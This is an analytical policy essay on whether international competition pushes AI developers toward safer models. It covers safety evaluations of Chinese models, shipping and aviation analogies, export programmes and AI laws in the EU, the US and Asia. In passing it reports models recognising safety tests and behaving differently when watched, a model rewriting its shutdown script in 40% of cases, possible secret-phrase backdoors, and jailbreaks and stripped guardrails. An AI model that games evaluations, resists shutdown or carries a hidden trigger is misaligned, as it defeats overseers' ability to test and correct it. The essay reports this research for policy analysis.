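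The rest of that assessment was less favorable. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added safeguards, as if a customer had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers. It tested the American models with their developers' safeguards on. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between those two options, but it doesn't cover a customer who uses Z.ai's own service, and CAISI warned that results there might differ. Judging by Concordia's figures for guardrails, the difference could be large. Part of the apparent gap in care between the two countries' developers may therefore be a difference between downloaded models and online services.

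CAISI's other tests provide less evidence about safety. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered capability and cost but not safeguards. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 dealt only with hacking. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the testers did not name. A low score means that the model is less dangerous, but also that it is less useful to companies that want to find their own security flaws. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which is more relevant to Moonshot's reputation.

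The American center has since been renamed, and its mandate explicitly includes advancing American interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's tasks evaluating "adversary" systems, searching them for hidden backdoors, resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. The center can still measure accurately under this mandate, but foreigners have reason to wonder how it decides which models to test and which results to publish.

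Some Chinese readers already distrust American safety assessments. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published by the business site Huxiu, is a translation of an American think tank's report on the risks of Chinese AI. The report recommended that Washington publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Huxiu editor's preface says that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. If a developer's home audience believes this, failing an American test does little harm to its reputation there.

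Distrust on the American side may do more harm to a race to the top. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee may be right, since a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would be very hard to find. But customers who conclude from this that no test can clear a Chinese model will not reward a Chinese developer for passing one, however good the tests become.

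### Tests that hide the names

China's official tests have often done little for anyone's reputation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Its first version included items on whether models seek power or show hostility to humanity, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In July 2025, CAICT released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable," three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter and translated some of the findings in its *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says CAICT reported most of its results anonymously. In another test, for example, CAICT reported that harmful output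 from "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% under attack, without naming the model.

An outsider who knows only that two of the 15 models are high-risk has to give each model the same chance of being one of them, about 13%. The developer of the safest model therefore gets no credit, and the developers of the two worst share their blame with everyone else. Anonymity still has advantages for safety, because companies are more willing to submit their models, the institute learns which weaknesses are common, and a developer that sees its own result can fix the problem. But these improvements come mostly from supervision rather than competition.

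CAICT changed the terms for 2026 by inviting companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Certificates could create the missing reward, at least inside China. They could also put pressure on companies that don't take part, since customers may start to ask why a developer has no certificate. Their value abroad is less certain. Staff from China's industry and public security ministries helped write CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance, so a foreign government might not accept CAICT's judgment of a Chinese company. CAICT's American counterpart has the same problem.

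### What a good result can hide

Even an honest tester can get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. Concordia AI checked its records for signs of this and often found them in two well-known tests, one of shutdown resistance and one of whether an AI agent turns against the people it works for. It advised caution in interpreting those results. Fangcun had the same problem with V4.1 Flash. This can happen even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone, because a model that has learned what safety tests look like may behave well in them and differently in actual use. In the earlier example, this would be like raising the careless developer's chance of passing from 10% to 50%.

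A model's ability to recognize tests probably casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If a model rewrites its shutdown script in 40% of cases even though it often suspects a test, there is a problem. The 2% that Fangcun measured after an explicit instruction is less reassuring, because the model might have obeyed only while it thought someone was watching. Recognition could also make results look worse, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along with it. Both effects make it harder for a developer to prove that it has made its model safer.

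Testers are also limited by what a developer lets them see. Concordia worked through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers, so it could judge the model's answers but not look inside the model. In principle, a developer could give a known tester a more cautious version than its customers get. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek did so, and Fangcun's use of the same public API as everyone else makes this harder to do. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, the way the model was hosted meant they could run only some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less precise than their estimates for other models.

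Open weights remove this obstacle. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not adjust what the testers saw, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests. But open weights also make the model hard to keep safe, because a user can run it without guardrails or alter it so that it no longer refuses anything. CAISI did not test altered versions, and it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

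A test result therefore describes a model in a particular setup. A bank that uses DeepSeek's guarded service can use Concordia's results with guardrails to judge roughly how safe that service is. Those results do little to reassure people worried about a catastrophe, because an attacker would download the weights and run the model without the guardrails. Developers of closed models can keep the guardrails on, but outsiders can check only as much as the developer allows.

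### What ship inspections have achieved

Shipping had a similar problem, which governments partly solved. Countries compete for ship registrations, and some have attracted owners with low fees and light rules. An owner can register a ship in a country it never visits. That country's government is then largely responsible for the ship's safety but has little reason to check it closely.

Under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, the maritime authorities of European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships that enter their ports. They detain ships that are unsafe and can ban repeat offenders. Every year they publish a ranking of flag states. Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* counts inspections and detentions over three years, for every flag with at least 30 inspections. The formula is public. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) takes a detention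 rate of 7% as the yardstick and adds a margin for bad luck, so that a flag with N inspections goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Palau's ships, for example, had 517 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would have meant 36 detentions, and the margin raises the limit to 46. Inspectors detained ships 60 times, which put Palau on the Paris MoU's *Black List* (2026). To reach the White List, a flag must stay below 7% by a similar margin, which for Palau would have meant no more than 26 detentions. A flag with only 30 inspections can't qualify even with no detentions, because 30 inspections are too few to show reliably that its rate is below 7%.

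According to Hansa, a flag's ranking affects the risk profile of each ship that flies it, and the profile helps determine how often inspectors board the ship. An owner who chooses a well-ranked flag can expect fewer inspections, so a country that wants registrations has a reason to improve its record. The White List currently has 40 flags, the Grey List 19 and the Black List 10.

In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre found that governments, international organizations and campaigners could offset the advantage of low standards by shutting substandard ships out of the benefits of global trade. Countries with lax registries raised their standards, but traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat when they opened second registries to win back business. She concludes that competition between registries moved standards toward the middle. If AI followed the same pattern, outside inspection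 might raise standards in the least careful countries while the most careful ones relaxed theirs.

Detention figures support part of this account. In 2013, according to MarineLink, inspectors detained 12.96% of inspected ships from blacklisted flags, 7.64% of those from the Grey List and 2.82% of those from the White List. The comparison is partly circular, because detentions determine the lists. But White List ships accounted for 88% of these inspections, which shows that most of the traffic had moved to, or stayed with, flags in good standing.

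Recent progress is harder to find. The Black List has shrunk by four flags from the 14 that Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* records for 2018, but the White List has also lost one. The three 2013 figures imply a detention rate of about 3.7%, while Paris MoU (2026) reports 4.03% for 2024 and 4.18% for 2025, along with 19 bans. The rise doesn't prove that ships are less safe, because inspectors may have become stricter or better at picking out bad ships. But it gives no sign that competitive pressure is still making ships safer.

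The system is also weak against shipowners who don't need a good reputation. Lloyd's List describes how flag registries that accept ships without scrutiny have helped a "dark fleet" of tankers evade sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela, with ships switching from one flag to another. Similarly, no ranking of developers would influence people choosing an AI model for an attack.

AI testing lacks several things that make the ship rankings credible. Many governments contribute inspections to one list under one formula, so no single country can easily tilt it against a rival. The rankings also draw on hundreds of inspections for a flag like Palau, whereas an AI model gets a handful of outside assessments, each with its own method, before a new version replaces it. Most importantly, a port authority can hold a ship in port until the owner repairs it, but nobody can hold back a model whose weights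 are already public. Inspectors would have to test open-weight models before release, which British and American officials have shown is possible with Kimi K3, but those officials had no power to delay the release.

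## Whether buyers abroad reward safer AI

Nobody can detain most AI models the way port inspectors detain ships, so much of the pressure on a careless developer would have to come from its customers. Exports can raise safety only if foreign governments or companies compare rival systems and safety affects which one they choose. Enough buyers must choose the safer system for the losing developer to notice, and that developer must respond by making its AI safer rather than cutting its price.

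### Bans on DeepSeek

At least once, an AI company has lost access to a foreign market over privacy, fixed the fault and regained access. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea at the urging of the country's privacy regulator. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores after about ten weeks. The pressure came from the regulator, not from Korean customers, who had been downloading the app in large numbers.

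Other governments restricted DeepSeek that year for much the same reason. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app because the company had not properly explained what it did with Italians' data. Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, citing the risk of information leaking across the border. Australia removed it from government devices, citing the amount of data it collected and a foreign government's power to demand that data. The Czech Republic banned it from public administration on similar grounds. Its cybersecurity agency's warning did not cover DeepSeek's open-weight models if users ran them locally, with no connection to the company's servers.

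That exception makes sense for data security, because the data never leaves the building. But it would not reduce catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so on any computer. None of these governments cited help with weapons or loss of control as its reason.

People also use "safety" for several other worries about Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, mentions censorship, privacy and weak protection against cyberattacks. Some American officials and politicians worry more that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on them, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

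A buyer can deal with much of this itself by keeping its data on its own servers, retraining a model that avoids certain political topics, and saving a copy of the weights in case the supplier cuts it off. None of these steps makes a catastrophe less likely, and running the model locally can even remove the developer's guardrails.

### What customers choose

Use of Chinese models grew quickly while governments were restricting DeepSeek's app. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers models from many companies, publishes how many tokens of text each model processes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* puts Chinese models at 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, or 53%. It was their 30th week in a row ahead of American models. Figures in Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026)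 work out at 50% for Chinese models and 11% for American ones in the week of October 5 to 11. Chu writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but the data are OpenRouter's. The counts seem to include only the most popular models, since nearly 40% of October's tokens are in neither country's total. Both countries' true shares could therefore be higher.

Token counts are a poor measure of how many customers a model has. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of the tokens on its marketplace in November 2026 to AI agents, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times to finish one task, which makes a cheap model attractive. OpenRouter's data also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer.

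The Chinese share would look smaller if it were measured by money instead of tokens. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a widely used index of capability. As an illustration, if every Chinese model cost $1.20 and every other model cost $4.81, Chinese developers would receive only 22% of the money for processing 53% of the tokens.

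At these prices, a company that used a billion tokens a month would have paid $1,200 for Kimi and $4,810 for GPT-5.2. If it thought GPT-5.2 was safer and otherwise no better, it would choose GPT-5.2 only if the extra safety was worth more than $3,610 a month to it. A bank might pay that more readily than a startup. If the extra safety reduced catastrophic risk, though, either would be paying for a benefit that went mostly to other people.

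Chinese models appeal to users because they are open as well as low-priced. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in August 2025, and by the end of that year developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a download brings the developer no direct income, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes the long-term viability of Chinese developers' business strategies as uncertain. A company that gives its model away loses little revenue when a user leaves, so it has less incentive to win that user back by improving safety.

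Several of the best-documented foreign customers of Chinese AI models are American. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models are gaining ground in the United States because they are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's and work well enough.

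When reporters asked about safety, Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers that keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of Reuters, said it had "substantially retrained" Qwen to meet its own standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Both companies evidently care about some kinds of safety. But because they could fix the problems without changing supplier, Alibaba kept two prominent users and had no commercial reason to fix anything. This weakness of the export route is specific to open-weight models, since an airline, for example, cannot buy a cheap, badly designed aircraft and redesign the controls.

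Buyers who made these choices may still care about catastrophic safety. Prices are easy to compare, but few buyers had safety results they could compare across the models they were considering. Better information might change some decisions, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it to change most of them.

### How Washington sells American AI

The US government advertises American AI as trustworthy. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited companies to form groups that would sell "secure" American technology abroad, from chips to finished applications (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). It had received 78 applications by July (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November it chose the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies lead them, because several lead more than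 one (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026).

The department has since renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence." American diplomats offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chosen groups also get faster export license reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI."

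The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for choosing the groups. Officials would consider whether a proposal met the program's requirements and advanced the president's policy goals, how it handled national security, and how good its cybersecurity was. Applicants had to describe their privacy and security measures. They did not have to submit test results on catastrophic risks, though officials could perhaps have asked about these under "other risk-mitigation considerations."

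The program is openly part of the rivalry with China. Applicants had to name their foreign competitors in each market, and they had a stronger case if the buyer was choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern." The rules excluded open-weight models from Chinese developers, however well they did in tests. The department did not rank the American proposals against each other and would accept any that served the national interest, so a group gained no advantage by being safer than another. The rivalry has therefore produced competition over financing, speed and diplomatic help, and safety appears mostly as cybersecurity.

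The AI Exports Program may not change many sales. A group chosen for it gets government support but not a contract. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration not to let the program become a way of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

In November 2026, AsiaOne reports, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

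Public labels can start a race to the top if they tell customers which product is safer. If a label showed only where a model came from, Airbnb would have to publish the same notice about using Qwen even if Alibaba made it the safest open-weight model in the world. If Chinese models are less safe on average, the label might move some customers to safer ones. But it would not reward Chinese developers for improving, and American developers would gain customers without having to improve. A label that listed every model's results on a standard safety test, regardless of its country of origin, would give both a reason to make their models safer.

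### Losing access to a safer model

Foreign buyers also want to know that a model will remain available. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until July 1.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no specific concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Before the model's release, the US government, UK AISI and private organizations had helped test its safeguards for thousands of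 hours in total, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but few models had been through so much outside testing.

A foreign company that had picked Fable 5 for its safeguards therefore lost access to it for 19 days, while a competitor using a less carefully guarded Chinese model could keep working. The safeguards had already annoyed some customers, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them too broad. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, which it said "carries real costs for us with customers." This precaution against catastrophic misuse conflicted with the privacy that many buyers want, and customers who dislike such precautions reward the developer that takes fewer of them.

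European officials responded to the shutdown by talking about independence. Henna Virkkunen, a senior member of the European Commission, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty," according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). At the end of June, Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026) reported that Austria wanted the EU to look into hosting Anthropic. The EU's most senior digital policy official went to Washington to sign a supply chain agreement, but he did not get the guarantee he most wanted, which was future access to American chips and models.

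That account comes from *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). Reiners thinks the Europeans overreacted. He argues that the order was a hasty response to a suspected jailbreak, and that the White House has better ways to coerce its allies than shutting down its own most profitable companies. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its AI system for 19 days has the same problem whatever Washington intended. The restrictions have also continued. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports a November rule that requires licenses for sales of AI chips to data centers in five more countries.

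Reiners suspects that Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible because they are cheap and offer an alternative to American suppliers. The OpenRouter figures can't show whether the June order had this effect, because Chinese models were already ahead six weeks before it. Their 30-week run in the lead, ending on November 22, began around the start of May.

Open weights have an advantage here because no government can switch off a model that a buyer has already downloaded, but this also means nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A buyer who puts reliable access first will therefore prefer the kind of model that is hardest to control after release. This conflict between reliable access and safety would be smaller if the United States promised its partners access and said in advance what evidence would justify an interruption. Reiners recommends guaranteed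 access, and Anthropic wants any power to block unsafe models to be governed by a transparent process set out in law. Such rules would let a government stop a dangerous model without making every foreign customer fear being cut off next.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

In other industries, buyers abroad have demanded safety and manufacturers have supplied it. An airline, for example, can fly a new type of aircraft only after the aviation authority in its own country accepts the design, and the authority can withdraw its approval.

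Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later, before the American regulator acted. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019 and Boeing 380. Boeing rewrote the flight-control software that had caused the crashes and agreed to more training for pilots. European officials did their own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the Americans. China's airlines didn't fly it again until 2023.

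Foreign authorities examined the MAX, sales moved to Airbus, and Boeing made the plane safer. But competition had also helped cause the problem. Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to answer a new Airbus model, and it had tried to spare airlines the expense of retraining their pilots. This cheaper approach won sales at first, and Boeing lost them only after people had died.

The reactor trade is an example of the stronger kind of evidence described earlier, in which the export version of a product is safer than the one sold at home. In the 1970s, Finland bought two Soviet reactors for its plant at Loviisa but insisted on a Western-style containment building, which Soviet reactors of that type lacked, and on Western control systems. Finland had a strict regulator and enough bargaining power to get these features, and no accident had forced it to ask for them.

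After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, many buyers stopped ordering reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, and Poland abandoned a half-built plant of Soviet design in 1990. Russia later won orders abroad with safer designs. The plant it built at Tianwan in China, which opened in 2007, was the first in the world with a core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it burns through the reactor vessel.

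Buyers of nuclear reactors have not always chosen the safest design. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates chose a South Korean reactor over a French one that had more layers of protection and cost more. The head of the French company compared the Korean reactor to a car without seat belts or airbags. The Emirates' regulator licensed it, and the American regulator later certified the design, so it met official safety standards. But beyond what a license required, the French reactor's extra protection did not outweigh its higher price. To compete in Europe, where utilities required more protection, the Koreans designed a version with a core catcher and a second containment wall.

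AI lacks three of the conditions that made this possible. One is that accidents are visible. Everyone knew the two Boeings had crashed, and investigators could recover the flight recorders and find the common cause within months. When someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, the developer may never find out, and outsiders may not learn which model was used. The worst AI accidents might also be too large to learn from, whereas aviation became safer over decades of crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people.

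Another missing condition is licensing in the buyer's country. Spending years on a review is worthwhile for aircraft and reactors because they are large, expensive, easy for officials to find and used for decades. European regulators said in 2025 that they would need another three to six years to approve the C919, a Chinese airliner that China had certified in 2022. An AI model would be obsolete by the end of such a review. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, and most countries have no authority that must approve it first.

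The last is liability. If an airliner crashes, an international treaty makes the airline compensate passengers' families up to a set amount even if it did nothing wrong. Airlines can in turn seek money from the manufacturer, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay its airline customers $1.77 billion over the MAX. In most countries with nuclear power, a plant's operator is liable for an accident regardless of who built the reactor. A buyer of aircraft or reactors therefore risks losing money if it ignores safety. A company that picks a cheap AI model risks much less, because it would rarely have to pay for what a stranger did with another copy of the same weights.

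Licensing is the condition that a buyer's country can create most quickly, at least for models that companies sell or operate there. Governments can't make AI accidents visible by decree, and courts could take years to settle who is liable for them. Licensing also doesn't depend on each customer caring about safety. Finnish households didn't have to compare reactor containment buildings, because their regulator did it for them. The EU has started to set its own requirements for advanced models that enter its market.

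## How national safety rules spread to other states

An EU rule on AI covers only the models that companies offer in the EU, but it can change what companies do elsewhere and what other governments require. A company may apply the strictest rule it faces to its products in every country, because making one version is cheaper than making two. A government may copy another country's law to save the work of writing its own, or wait to see how a rule turns out abroad before deciding whether to adopt it. It may also change its rules under pressure from a stronger country.

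Weak rules can spread in most of these ways too. A government can copy a lax law, conclude that a strict one drove business away, or drop a rule under threat. Only companies' preference for selling a single version spreads mainly strict rules, because a product that meets the strictest rule can usually be sold everywhere.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Since the late 1960s, federal law has let California set its own limits on car exhaust, and since 1977 it has let other states adopt California's limits in place of the federal ones. More than a dozen have done so. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level and let California go further. In *Trading Up*, David Vogel called this upward pull the California effect. Carmakers could still sell dirtier cars elsewhere, but as more states adopted California's limits, making a separate design for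 the remaining states became less worthwhile.

Rivalry between manufacturers helped spread strict limits on car emissions from the United States to Europe. In the 1980s, German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in the United States, so they could adapt to stricter European limits more easily than French and Italian makers of small cars could. West Germany pushed for those limits, partly out of alarm about dying forests. A company that already meets a strict standard has a reason to want its rivals held to the same standard, and this is the most direct way for competition to spread a safety rule.

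The California effect also depends on the federal government allowing it. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions withdrawing the permission California needed for its electric-car rules, and California sued.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described the European equivalent in 2012 and named it the Brussels effect. By her account, companies adopt a strict EU rule worldwide if the European market is too large to leave, the EU can enforce the rule, and a separate European version would cost too much. The rule must also concern something that can't easily move, such as European consumers, unlike a bank's trading, which can shift to another country. Companies that have adopted the rule may then ask their own governments to impose it on local competitors.

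This example uses invented numbers to show how these conditions work together. Suppose a company earns 100 from European sales before compliance costs. Making its whole product meet the EU rule costs 30. Making a separate European version costs 50, of which 10 is for compliance and 40 is for running two versions, so the company follows the rule everywhere. If running two versions cost only 5, the company would make the European version for 15 and keep selling the old product elsewhere. If it earned only 12 from European sales, it would leave Europe. And if breaking the rule carried a 10% chance of a fine of 100, the company would expect to lose only 10 and might ignore the rule.

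Companies can also respond differently to the same law. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America so that the law would not cover them.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Frontier AI meets the market-size condition fairly well. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and few developers want to give up that market. But a developer can withhold one product from the EU without leaving the market. Meta's license for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

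Whether a developer can split its product by region depends on which part the rule affects. A frontier model is very expensive to train, and a developer normally sells the same one everywhere. If a rule changes the main training run, a second run for other countries would make little sense. Later adjustments are cheaper, so a developer can make different ones for each region, and it can switch guardrails on or off by customer location. Paperwork is the easiest part to split. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance document for California's law.

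The results of safety tests are hard to confine to one region. If a developer tests a model for Europe and finds that it can help build a weapon, it knows this about the model it sells everywhere. It may have to tell regulators, or explain itself later if something goes wrong. But the test helps other countries only if it comes before the model's first release anywhere. If the developer launches in the United States and tests for Europe three months later, the test does not protect American customers during those months.

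Developers can't confine open weights to one region, because anyone can copy them across a border. An EU rule that stopped a developer from publishing dangerous weights would therefore protect people outside the EU too, but it wouldn't protect even Europeans if the developer published the weights elsewhere.

### The EU's law and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, this gives

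6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. A successor trained with slightly more than three times as much computation would cross it. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they have systemic risk.

Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and in many cases use independent evaluators. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. All four bear on catastrophic risk, which sets the code apart from most AI regulation.

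Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The code's effect on companies' worldwide policies has been uneven. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code came out. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, but it still signed the code. About three weeks after signing, xAI (2025) published a framework organized around two risks, malicious use and loss of control. These companies may cover the code's other risks in documents for the AI Office, but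 then Europe would get a commitment that other countries do not.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

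Some of the duties still have no settled meaning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published almost three months after enforcement began, examines how to interpret the code's commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Developers must divide the work among people who oversee the risk, own it, monitor it and provide assurance that the controls work. The report offers a checklist because it found this part needed the most clarification. The AI Office also spent part of 2026 working out who should count as a qualified, independent evaluator. A company deciding whether to ignore the code therefore knows the maximum fine but not how likely it is to be fined.

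### What American states borrowed

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. It covers AI that helps with weapons, AI that commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control, but not manipulation. It doesn't require outside evaluation, although developers must disclose how much they used it. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation.

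Much of this resembles the EU code, but both draw on frameworks that companies had already written. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, including ones from Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. It finds that they share elements such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protection of model weights. Lawmakers in Sacramento and Brussels could have taken these ideas from the companies rather than from each other.

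In August 2025, OpenAI urged California's governor to treat developers that had signed the EU code as complying with the state's rules. The final law lets California accept equivalent federal rules, but not the EU code. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which mostly required things the company already did. Its position was like that of the German carmakers, though the rivals the law would bind were mainly American.

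New York's borrowing from California is easier to prove. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she said that it built on California's framework. Amendments brought it closer to California's law and removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. Disclosure rules have spread among the states more easily than powers to stop a release. By August 2026 Illinois had also passed a law, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) describes all three states' laws as requiring top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

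### Laws in Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it puts extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, requires labels on AI-generated material, and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. South Korea left out the EU's list of banned uses and most of its penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

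Japan borrowed less. Its 2025 law promotes AI research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government and sets no fines. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and requires checks on the high-risk ones. Kazakhstan's law, signed in November 2025, includes bans that resemble the EU's, such as one on social scoring. Both countries borrowed mainly from the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with how people use AI, which do little about catastrophic risk. Those parts are the easiest to apply in a country without frontier developers, because a Vietnamese official can inspect a hospital in Hanoi but would have trouble inspecting a training run in California.

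Other states have copied the structure of the EU's AI law more than its rules on the most dangerous models, and they have copied its penalties least. A Korean fine of $20,000 would be less than a large developer's legal bill for reviewing South Korea's law. A company might still comply because it wants good relations with the government, or because it already complies with the stricter EU law.

### China's rules abroad

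Few countries, if any, appear to have copied China's mandatory registration and testing of AI models. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law resembled China's in requiring local data storage, but Vietnam's AI law looks more European. China has required labels on some AI-generated material since January 2023 and tightened the rules in September 2025. The EU, South Korea and India have since adopted labeling requirements, but the EU's first draft dates from 2021, so the order of events doesn't show that any of them followed China.

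Much of the Chinese system controls political content, which many governments can't or don't want to police in the same way. The 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore export a model that never went through registration, whereas a safer version for export would be strong evidence of a race to the top.

China's binding rules do little about catastrophic risk, but official guidance has gone further. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the government warned about AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and discussed loss of human control over advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A Chinese developer that wanted to address these dangers therefore didn't need to learn about them from the EU.

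### A possible European trace in DeepSeek's policy

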